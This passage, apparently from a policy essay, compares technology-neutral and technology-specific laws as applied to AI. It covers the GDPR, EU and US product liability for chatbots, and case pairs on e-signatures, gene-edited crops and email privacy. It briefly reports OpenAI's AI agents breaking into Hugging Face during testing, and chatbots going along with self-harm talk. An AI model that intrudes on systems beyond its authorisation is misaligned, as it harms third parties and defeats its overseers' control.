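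Websites responded with consent banners, many of which broke the rules. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 banners on popular British websites and found that 11.8% met minimum legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. The rule changed how websites look, but it probably did not reduce tracking much, since many people click whatever makes the banner go away. It has also been hard to fix. The European Commission proposed a replacement in 2017 but withdrew it in 2025 after governments and Parliament failed to agree.

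### The changes proposed in November 2025

The Commission then tried again with the Digital Omnibus, a package amending several digital laws. It presented the package as saving €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The most contested proposal would change the definition of personal data. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*, information would no longer be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, and the Commission could specify when this applies to pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.

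The Commission presented this as following a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, replied (2026) that it departed from the Court's case law and would "significantly narrow the concept". They also objected to letting the Commission decide what falls outside the law.

Other proposals would have named AI in the GDPR. A new Article 88c, described in Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train and test AI systems. Another proposal would have loosened the restrictions on sensitive data in AI development. The Commission also wanted people to set their cookie preferences once, for instance in their browser, and websites to respect them.

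EU member states' governments agreed their Council position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. They kept the existing definition of personal data and added rules on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They dropped the proposed Article 88c. Companies could still train AI on personal data under the GDPR's ordinary legitimate-interests test, and people could still object, according to Rudl's (2026) *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). The governments accepted an exception for sensitive data in AI, with more safeguards than the Commission had proposed.

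They rejected the browser setting after France and Germany warned that it could hurt European business. Their position would keep the cookie rule with more exemptions, including one for measuring audiences, and bar websites from repeating a request for four months after the user answered it. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position.

None of this is law yet. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members of the European Parliament have tabled to the privacy provisions. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two institutions will then negotiate a final text.

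### How the principles do on the four tests

Data protection law has continued to cover new technologies better than any other rule examined so far. Its definition of personal data has hardly changed since 1995, and it covered search engines and chatbots without amendment. But the definition is over-inclusive. Nearly any information can relate to somebody, so a law written for organisations that keep files on people also applies to a model trained on much of the web, and parts of the law are hard to apply sensibly to such a model.

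Compliance is uneven. Most organisations have privacy notices and someone responsible for data protection, but the banner study and the ChatGPT investigation suggest that many break substantive rules. For AI training, regulators can't measure compliance until they agree on what the law requires.

There is good evidence that data protection law has changed companies' behaviour. Google removes links that it would otherwise have kept. OpenAI gave Europeans new controls within weeks of the Italian order. In June 2024, after Ireland's regulator intervened, Meta postponed training its models on Europeans' public posts. It began the training in May 2025, with a form for objecting.

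Data protection rules have needed little redrafting to cover new technologies, but courts and regulators have had to do a great deal of interpretation. Applying the rules to search engines took a court case lasting several years, and the European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models is mostly guidance on how regulators should investigate each one. Companies bear much of the expense. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, has argued that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20% for European firms compared with American ones.

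### Did the principles last because nobody enforced them?

Critics can argue, less generously, that the GDPR has survived technical change because, like the Martens clause, it settles few questions. On this view, a principle such as "legitimate interests" is vague enough to fit anything, and nobody has a reason to demand the repeal of a law that rarely costs anyone money.

Enforcement figures lend this some support. PPC Land reports that 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. Fines across Europe that year totalled €1.15 billion, but Ireland imposed nearly half of that, almost all of it in one decision against TikTok. By noyb's count, Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large technology companies. In January 2025, an EU court told the Irish regulator to investigate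 a complaint about Meta that dated from the GDPR's first day.

The law is less weak than these numbers suggest. Many cases are small complaints that a regulator can resolve with a letter. Regulators can also order a company to stop, and the Garante's order had more effect than its fine. Large fines go uncollected mainly because companies are still challenging them in court. Businesses have also lobbied hard to narrow the definition of personal data, which suggests that the law has force. That definition is more broad than vague, and Costeja González won because the Court read it as written.

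The criticism is stronger for language models. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) wrote in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that data protection law could help against unfair algorithms "if effectively enforced". Four years after ChatGPT's launch, Europe's regulators still disagree about which lawful basis supports training, and the courts have not settled what the accuracy principle requires of a chatbot. The EU has adopted deadlines for cross-border investigations, which apply from 2027 and should make it harder for a case to stay with the Irish regulator for seven years. Regulators will still have to decide what the law requires OpenAI to do for someone like Holmen.

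## Product liability: one test of defect, from cars to chatbots

Regulators do most of the enforcement of data protection law, while product liability law relies on people to sue the maker of a product that injured them. A court decides after the accident whether the product was defective.

### From a wooden wheel to strict liability

In the nineteenth century, someone hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only the seller, because they had no contract with the maker. Courts made exceptions for a few dangerous products, such as mislabelled poison, and lawyers argued about which others should qualify.

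Donald MacPherson was injured when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled on a Buick he had bought from a dealer. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it properly. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court ruled that Buick owed him a duty of care. Judge Benjamin Cardozo replaced the existing list of dangerous things with the principle behind it, that a maker must take care whenever carelessness would foreseeably endanger users. He observed that this principle stays the same even as the things it applies to change.

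MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit the user's forehead. California's Supreme Court held the maker strictly liable, meaning that it had to pay for harm caused by a defect even if it had taken care. Most American states followed. In Europe, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, which built support for a similar law. The European Community's 1985 directive on defective products required every member state to adopt strict liability.

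### Two tests of defect

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A glass bottle that explodes in someone's hand fails. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces the 1985 text, uses a version of this test. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider both what the public at large may expect and foreseeable misuse by children. A maker cannot escape liability just by listing every possible danger in a warning.

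Expectations are a poor guide when a product is so new that the public has none. American courts therefore often use the risk-utility test for designs, which compares the product with a safer version. In its simplest form, a design is defective if

B < (n₀ − n₁) × L

Here B is the yearly cost of the safer design, including any lost usefulness, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of injuries per year under the existing and safer designs, and L is the cost of each injury. Many states require plaintiffs to identify a workable alternative design. California lets plaintiffs use either test, and once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

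The risk-utility test makes strict liability for designs less strict than it sounds, because asking whether a safer design was worth its cost is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot with ten million users and has trained it to be agreeable. In long conversations with people in despair, it sometimes goes along with talk of self-harm. The risk is foreseeable because any group of ten million people includes many in crisis. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

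A safer design might add a second model that checks for signs of crisis, stops any role play and directs the user to a helpline. It would also raise false alarms, interrupting novelists and grieving people who only wanted to talk. If the second model costs $6 million a year to run and users value what they lose to false alarms at $10 million, B is $16 million.

Suppose the existing design contributes to four deaths a year and the monitor would prevent two. American transport regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the benefit is $26 million and the existing design is defective. If the monitor would prevent only one death, the benefit falls to $13 million and the design passes.

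Juries rarely see such a calculation, but it shows what the parties would argue about. The cost of a monitor is fairly easy to estimate, but the number of deaths it would prevent is open to dispute. The company can argue that a user was already ill, or that a chatbot which cuts people off would drive some of them away from a conversation that was helping. Even if the design fails the test, the family must also show that the defect contributed to this death.

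The consumer-expectation test may be simpler here. Few parents expect a program their child uses for homework to encourage self-harm. It is harder to say what an adult is entitled to expect after reading a warning and choosing a dark role-playing character.

### Is software a product?

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity. A program sold on a disk probably qualified, but it was unclear whether the same program did when a user downloaded it or ran it on the maker's servers.

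Courts had also long separated objects from ideas. In 1991, an American appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, reasoning that the information in a book is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction.

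The 2024 directive adds software to the definition of a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable if the software is defective.

Information is still not a product, so the directive's text doesn't settle whether it covers a chatbot's harmful reply. Such a reply looks much like the horseradish advice, but software produces it by running, and the directive's preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". A court could reasonably treat the reply as a malfunction of the software, especially as the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm.

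### Proving a defect in an opaque system

Someone hurt by a broken wheel can show a court the wheel. Herbosch explains in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that a defect is harder to show in a machine-learning system, because programmers do not specify how the system should reach an answer and it may carry out billions of computations to produce one. Even its developers therefore find its output hard to predict and often impossible to explain.

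The 2024 directive still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it makes each easier to prove. If a father sues over a chatbot's effect on his daughter and presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include safety tests and conversation logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the father shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

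If the evidence is still too complex for him to prove his case to the usual standard, he has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. He does not have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. How much this helps will depend on what judges in 27 countries regard as excessive difficulty, and on whether families can afford experts to interpret what companies disclose.

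### Products that change after sale

Under the 1985 directive, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence suited products such as wheels and kettles, which leave the factory finished, but a chatbot may change every few weeks after it goes on sale. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes an American suit, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which the family of a 23-year-old man alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to the model GPT-4o.

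Under the 2024 directive, a maker that can still send updates keeps control of the product and therefore remains liable for defects that arise later from its software, including faulty updates and behaviour the system learns in use. It is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A change that substantially increases the risk can make the product legally new and restart the ten-year period for bringing claims. But releasing a safer version does not by itself prove that the older one was defective.

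These rules fit a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. They fit a publicly downloadable model less well, because its developer cannot update other people's copies. If someone substantially modifies a copy and supplies it commercially, that person becomes liable as its manufacturer.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products that first reach the market or enter use after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a chatbot that changes substantially after that date will probably come under the new ones. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and some were late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* ("New product liability") that Austria's government still had not put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

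### What the EU left out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear any losses caused by its AI agent. Those customers could not claim under the directive, because their losses would be purely financial.

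In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make it easier to prove claims based on fault, which can cover a wider range of harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament is split over reviving it. In a debate in October 2026, socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act.

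Van Sparrentak's point about testing concerns a real gap. In summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The 2024 directive would help a company in Hugging Face's position little, because only individuals can claim and it excludes data used for work. A developer can also escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so harm from a model still in testing may fall outside the directive even when the victim is an individual. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) notes that such incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible before a system is released commercially.

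### The American chatbot cases

American courts have had to answer the same questions without a new statute. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, where engineers had developed the underlying technology. The companies argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims.

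On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore challenge the lack of age checks and the decision to give characters human mannerisms. Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal could test the ruling.

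In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman argues that intangible things are never products. In Goldman's view, the line between an app's design and its content is illusory, because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app communicates. The objection has force for a chatbot's human mannerisms, which are both design and content, but it is weaker for a missing age check, which a court can assess without judging any message. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment forbids governments to require age checks online, but a month after the Character AI ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

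The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that its design was defective. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. In February 2026, a judge ordered one court to handle the case together with similar ones, as the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in the group. They are still pending, with no reported ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

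The group's name is an administrative label and weak evidence that courts are willing to accept product claims, although *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) treats it as a further sign that they are. The paper's account of social media cases is more informative. A California judge ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims against the companies. In March 2026, a jury in that litigation found that Instagram and YouTube had been negligently designed and run. The plaintiff won without the court classifying the platforms as products, though she had to prove carelessness, as MacPherson did.

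Other suits concern how far a developer is responsible for what users do. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

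State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, particularly for children. A state can accuse a company of misleading consumers regardless of whether it sold them a product or a service. Iowa has also brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, an activity that the EU directive may not cover. All nine state suits are at an early stage.

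### How product liability does on the four tests

Product liability has covered physical goods for more than a century. Cardozo's reasoning about a car also applies to power tools and drones, with no list of products to update. Coverage of software has been less certain because the word "product" suggested a physical object, even though the test of defect named no device. Bennett Moses's example of road safety rules that apply only to vehicles has the same weakness, since the duty is neutral but the term that triggers it is narrower.

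Compliance here means that makers of defective products pay for the harm they cause. Often they don't, because most injured people never make a claim. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, estimated in 1991 that about one in ten Americans injured in accidents sought compensation from whoever might be responsible. Chatbot claims are probably harder to bring than most, since a family may not know about the conversations.

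Evidence on whether product liability makes products safer is mixed. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed studies of cars, light aircraft and a childhood vaccine in 2010, and found little sign that lawsuits had made them safer. They argued that regulation and customers' concern for safety already push manufacturers to make safer products. Chatbot companies did change their products after families sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and two months later Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. No court had found either company liable, but both also faced bad publicity and pressure from legislators, so the lawsuits only partly explain the changes.

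The EU amended the 1985 directive only once before replacing it after 39 years. The 1999 amendment extended it to unprocessed farm products after the outbreak of mad cow disease. Courts, litigants and insurers bear most of the cost of keeping the law up to date. Those costs tend to come late, because judges can clarify the law only when someone brings a case, and a settlement such as Garcia's leaves the question open for later cases.

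### When the harm is very large

Product liability works best for injuries that are frequent, moderate in size and easy to trace. Some of the harms people fear from frontier models, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, would be rare, very large and hard to trace.

A court normally awards damages only after someone has been harmed. The threat of damages may make a company careful, but victims of a catastrophe gain little from a right to sue. American judges can order a defendant to stop a dangerous activity, but federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete and imminent injury. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone could use the courts to prevent an AI disaster, even though AI executives warn of one.

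The threat of damages also weakens when a company could not pay them. A company with assets A that causes a loss L can pay no more than the smaller of the two. If the yearly chance of disaster is p, its expected payment is

p × min(L, A)

Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $10 million. A precaution that halves the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society and $5 million to the developer. If it costs $100 million a year, liability alone gives the developer no reason to take it.

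The EU's new product liability directive forbids member states to cap a maker's liability, which the 1985 directive allowed. This helps victims only if the company can pay. If the company is bankrupt, the new directive lets governments compensate victims through special funds, preferably without public money, but does not require them to set any up.

Finally, nobody may be able to trace the harm to a particular model. An attacker might use several models, or run a downloaded one that keeps no records. Under the directive, a third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the liability of a maker whose product was defective, and courts presume a defect if a product cannot keep the logs the law requires. But these rules help only once someone has identified the product. A maker can also escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence might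 often succeed for frontier models, whose dangerous abilities sometimes surprise their developers. However, the preamble says that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

### Proposed remedies

Compulsory insurance would give victims a source of payment and insurers a reason to inspect developers. In the United States, for example, each nuclear plant must carry private insurance, and after a serious accident all reactor operators contribute to a common pool. Together these provide about $16 billion, which would cover less than 2% of the loss in the example above. The EU directive excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, so even general product liability law makes an exception for a technology that can cause enormous losses.

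Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If one in 100 such accidents would have become a $100 billion catastrophe, the developer would pay an extra $1 billion for each accident. It would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. These odds are hard to estimate, and experts dispute them. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for the actual harm.

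When victims can't identify which company made the product that harmed them, courts could divide the damages among several manufacturers. California's Supreme Court did this in 1980 for women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that caused cancer in some of the daughters. Many companies had sold the same drug, so the court made each pay according to its share of the market. AI models differ far more than those pills did, and a developer's large market share may be weak evidence that an attacker used its model.

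Other proposals would change what developers do before anyone is hurt. Herbosch recommends limited record-keeping duties tied to existing law, which would make later claims easier to prove. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Because it would cover only models with that capability, someone would have to test a model to know whether it was covered. Bills pending in Congress also address developers' liability.

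## Pairs of laws that tackled the same problem in both ways

Product liability has lasted more than a century, while the cruiser limits of 1922 lasted less than 15 years. But neutral wording may have little to do with the difference, and a naval treaty in neutral terms would probably have collapsed in 1936 as well. Japan could leave the naval treaties by giving notice, and no court could have ordered it to scrap a cruiser. Buick had no way to withdraw from the law of negligence, and a court can seize a car maker's assets if the company refuses to pay damages. A government that fears losing a war may also break rules that a company would obey to avoid a fine.

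A fairer comparison pairs two laws that dealt with the same problem, only one of which named a technique. Such pairs also help test the claim in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) that long-standing general law usually copes with inventions better than "bespoke but brittle rules".

### Electronic signatures

In March 1995 Utah passed the first comprehensive law on digital signatures. The term meant one technique, public-key cryptography. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) explains it with an example. Alice has two matching keys, a private one she keeps secret and a public one anyone can look up. When she signs a contract, her software condenses the text into a short code and encrypts that code with her private key. Bob's software decrypts it with her public key and compares the result with a code made from the copy he received. If the two codes match, someone with Alice's private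 key signed the contract and nobody has altered it since. Bob still can't be sure the key belongs to Alice, so a certification authority checks her identity and issues an electronic certificate linking her to the key.

Under the Utah act, a digital signature had the force of a handwritten one if it relied on a certificate from a state-licensed authority, and courts had to presume that the person named in the certificate had signed. People could still use other electronic marks, but without those advantages. By April 1996, five more states had considered or passed bills modelled on Utah's.

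Congress took the opposite approach in 2000 with a law that stops courts from rejecting a signature merely because it is electronic (U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, 2023). Any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" counts as a signature if a person adopts it with the intent to sign, so a typed name or a click on a button can qualify. States may set alternative requirements only if they do not favour a specific technology, although they may choose one for their own purchasing.

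Public-key cryptography then became essential to the internet for purposes such as securing the connection between a browser and a website, but hardly anybody used it to sign contracts. Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, put the number of internet contracts relying on digital signature certificates at close to zero. Online shops had little reason to make customers register for a certificate. As Udell (2002), in *Utah's PKI experiment*, observed, they preferred to write off fraud as a business expense, and customers' liability for credit card misuse was capped at $50. Biddle pointed out that under Utah's act, by contrast, someone who carelessly let a thief get hold of a private key faced potentially unlimited losses.

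Utah amended its digital signature act in 1996, 2000 and 2005. By December 2005, the state's former chief information officer thought repealing it was not a bad thing because nobody was using it (Windley, 2005, *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*). The legislature repealed the act in spring 2006. According to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, it did so because the technology had not caught on in Utah and the state's commitment to a single technology was out of line with later technology-neutral laws.

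The Utah act failed because lawmakers guessed wrongly about what people would use public-key cryptography for. The technology itself is still in daily use. The federal law has done better, but it attempts less. If a stranger types Alice's name at the foot of a contract, a court must work out from other evidence who typed it, which is the problem Utah had tried to solve. The federal law has also needed additions. It applies to transactions, which left doubt about documents that one person signs alone, such as a trust. In March 2026 Utah passed a separate act, summarised in the National Notary Association's *UT House Bill 181*, to let people sign estate planning documents electronically.

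### Altered crops

The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) defines them by how they are made. An organism is a GMO if its genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. GMOs need a risk assessment and authorisation before sale. The directive exempts mutagenesis, which at the time mostly meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants, as breeders had done for decades.

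Gene editing made that exemption hard to apply. The best-known technique, CRISPR, dates from 2012 and lets breeders change a chosen point in a plant's DNA. One breeder might irradiate thousands of wheat seeds until a particular gene stops working in one of them, while another disables the same gene with CRISPR. Both cause a mutation without adding foreign DNA. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared, or mostly developed, since the directive. The first breeder could therefore sell the wheat like any other variety, but the second needed authorisation.

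The judgment kept new techniques under the directive but also made the directive over-inclusive and hard to enforce. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges that laboratories can't distinguish an edited plant from a conventionally bred one with identical DNA. An importer could therefore sell edited wheat as ordinary wheat with little risk of detection. A 2021 European Commission study concluded that the old law was not fit to regulate such plants.

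The EU adopted the new regulation on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the old GMO rules govern edited plants until then. It will divide these plants into two categories. Plants whose changes could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding will be exempt from the GMO rules once authorities have verified their status. The regulation limits the size and number of these changes, allowing more in plants that carry more copies of the genome. Plants with more complex changes will stay under the GMO rules, as will any edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

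The European Parliament's announcement, reprinted by Europe Sun as *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes a shift towards regulating plants by what they "finally look like genetically" instead of how people made them. The shift is only partial, because the regulation covers a plant only if its breeder used targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis, which inserts genes from species that could cross with the plant. A breeder who invents another technique may have to start again under the 2001 law. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, note that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no pathway of their own.

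Under a rule Canada developed in the 1990s, regulators review a plant if it has a trait that is new to its species in Canada and could affect safety or the environment, whether the breeder used genetic engineering, radiation or ordinary crossing. In 1995 they reviewed a herbicide-tolerant canola that breeders had made with a chemical mutagen, a method that European law exempted. When gene editing arrived, the rule covered it without amendment. But breeders could not easily tell when a trait was new enough to count, so the authorities issued guidance in 2022 and 2023. Under that guidance, many edited plants without foreign DNA need no review. Critics objected that it let companies decide whether their own plants needed review.

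Canada's rule has needed less redrafting, and it fits the risk better if the risk comes from the plant itself. But many Europeans object to genetic engineering itself, whatever traits it produces, and want to know when breeders have used it. A rule based on traits would not address their objection. When Parliament approved the new regulation, a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused it of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Canadian farmers also grow far more genetically modified crops than European farmers, but that difference is poor evidence about legal drafting, because several European governments opposed the crops and would probably have done so under any definition.

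### Old email

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 set rules for police who wanted to get email from the company storing it. To get an unopened message stored for 180 days or less, they needed a warrant, which required probable cause to suspect a crime. They could get an older message with a subpoena or a court order that was easier to obtain than a warrant, as long as they notified the user. The distinction made some sense at the time because storage was expensive and people usually downloaded their mail, so a message still on a company's computer after six months looked abandoned.

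Storage then became so cheap that people stopped deleting their email. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a free gigabyte for each user, hundreds of times what some rivals offered. Years of private email accumulated on company servers, and most of it was more than 180 days old and so had weaker legal protection.

The technology-neutral counterpart is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line was not a search, because the agents had not entered anyone's property. It abandoned the requirement of physical entry in *Katz v. United States* (1967), after FBI agents recorded a gambler's calls with a microphone attached to the outside of a phone booth. Courts now ask whether a person expected privacy and whether society regards that expectation as reasonable. The Supreme Court has since applied this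 test to heat sensors aimed at a house and to months of location records from a mobile phone.

Investigators in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) had obtained about 27,000 of a herbal supplement seller's emails without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that people reasonably expect their email to be private, and that the 1986 act was unconstitutional so far as it allowed such searches. Large email companies then began to demand warrants nationwide, although the ruling bound courts in only four states. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that the 180-day distinction no longer had a principled basis. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to remove the distinction, but the Senate never passed the bill.

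The constitutional test aged better, but in 1986 it was of little use to email users. The Supreme Court had held in 1979 that callers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dialled, because they revealed those numbers to the telephone company. Nobody knew whether the same reasoning applied to email. Congress passed the act partly because of that doubt, and it protected recent email 24 years before the *Warshak* ruling. The test also had the advantage, unrelated to its wording, that a constitutional rule overrides a conflicting statute.

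### Cases that point the other way

Some technology-neutral laws have worked less well as technology changed. In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, Greenberg (2016) argues that the neutral terms of the US Copyright Act of 1976 became tied to the technology of their time. The act gives copyright owners control over public performances, including transmissions to the public by "any device or process". Congress chose this wording partly to overturn two rulings that had let cable companies relay television broadcasts without paying.

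Aereo, a company founded in 2012, streamed broadcast television over the internet, using a separate coin-sized antenna for each subscriber. Each subscriber watched an individual recording, so Aereo argued that it was making thousands of private transmissions rather than a public one. Its engineers had designed the system around an earlier court ruling. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three, mainly because its service closely resembled the cable systems that Congress meant the 1976 Copyright Act to cover. Aereo then applied for the licence that the act gives to cable systems, but the Copyright Office refused to process its application. The company filed for bankruptcy that November.

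Greenberg's criticism is strong, because the neutral text gave inventors little guidance and the judges interpreted it by looking back at an old machine. However, the act covered internet streaming without amendment and gave the broadcasters the protection Congress had intended, so its main fault in this case was unpredictability.

A law about video cassettes has lasted surprisingly well. In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of films rented by Robert Bork, a nominee to the Supreme Court. The next year Congress forbade any "video tape service provider" to disclose what its customers watched. The definition covers businesses that rent, sell or deliver video cassettes "or similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal judge in California held that the definition could cover the streaming service Hulu, reasoning that Congress cared about the content and not the medium. Congress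 has amended the act once, in 2013, to let customers consent online to sharing their viewing history. Lawyers have since used the act against hundreds of websites that show videos and send data about viewers to Meta. Courts disagree about which of those viewers count as customers, a problem of interpretation that usually arises with technology-neutral laws.

*The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (Ohm, 2010) raises a different objection, which applies to laws that give powers to the state. If a law lets police record the numbers dialled on a telephone, the power lapses as people move to another medium, and legislators must then debate whether police should have it there. Under neutral wording, the power extends to the new medium without a vote. In 2001 Congress widened the law on recording dialled numbers to cover any "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information",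 which brought in internet traffic information that can reveal far more about a person. Criminals can exploit the gap while legislators argue, but Ohm's point is still strong where the main worry is government overreach. Obsolescence makes legislators reconsider the power, much like the expiry date in the balloon declaration.

Dickinson would leave more of the adapting to judges, but judges can also tie a rule to a technology. To decide when someone could sue a website's owner in a distant state, an American court in 1997 distinguished "passive" sites, which only displayed information, from "active" ones, which did business with visitors. This test lost favour faster than Utah's statute did. By 2001 Geist, in *Is There a There There*, considered it increasingly outdated, and courts had begun moving to a test based on a site's effects.

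### What the pairs show

The technology-specific law aged worse in all three pairs, and each time lawmakers had relied on an assumption that was wrong or stopped being true. Utah expected strangers to sign contracts with certificates, the EU treated mutagenesis as a settled set of old methods, and Congress assumed nobody would keep old email on a server. The video law relied on little beyond the cassette, and its word "similar" allowed for the cassette's replacement. Naming a technology in a law seems less risky than relying on a forecast of how people will use it.

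As with data protection, courts and agencies did much to adapt the neutral laws, but not always faster than legislatures acted. The EU adopted new crop rules eight years after the 2018 judgment, and Utah repealed its act after 11 years, but email users waited 24 years for the *Warshak* ruling. A specific law is therefore most likely to fail where legislators cannot agree on a correction, as happened with the 180-day rule even after the House voted unanimously to correct it.

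Like the cases in the survey of arms limits, these pairs were chosen because they are notable, so they can't show how often either kind of law succeeds. Legal scholars write about Utah's act because it failed so plainly, but they write little about laws that name a device and work without trouble. A selection that began with copyright and video rental would have favoured specific rules. The two laws in a pair may also affect each other. For example, the federal signature law contributed to the failure of Utah's.

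## A general AI law in the EU and separate AI rules in China

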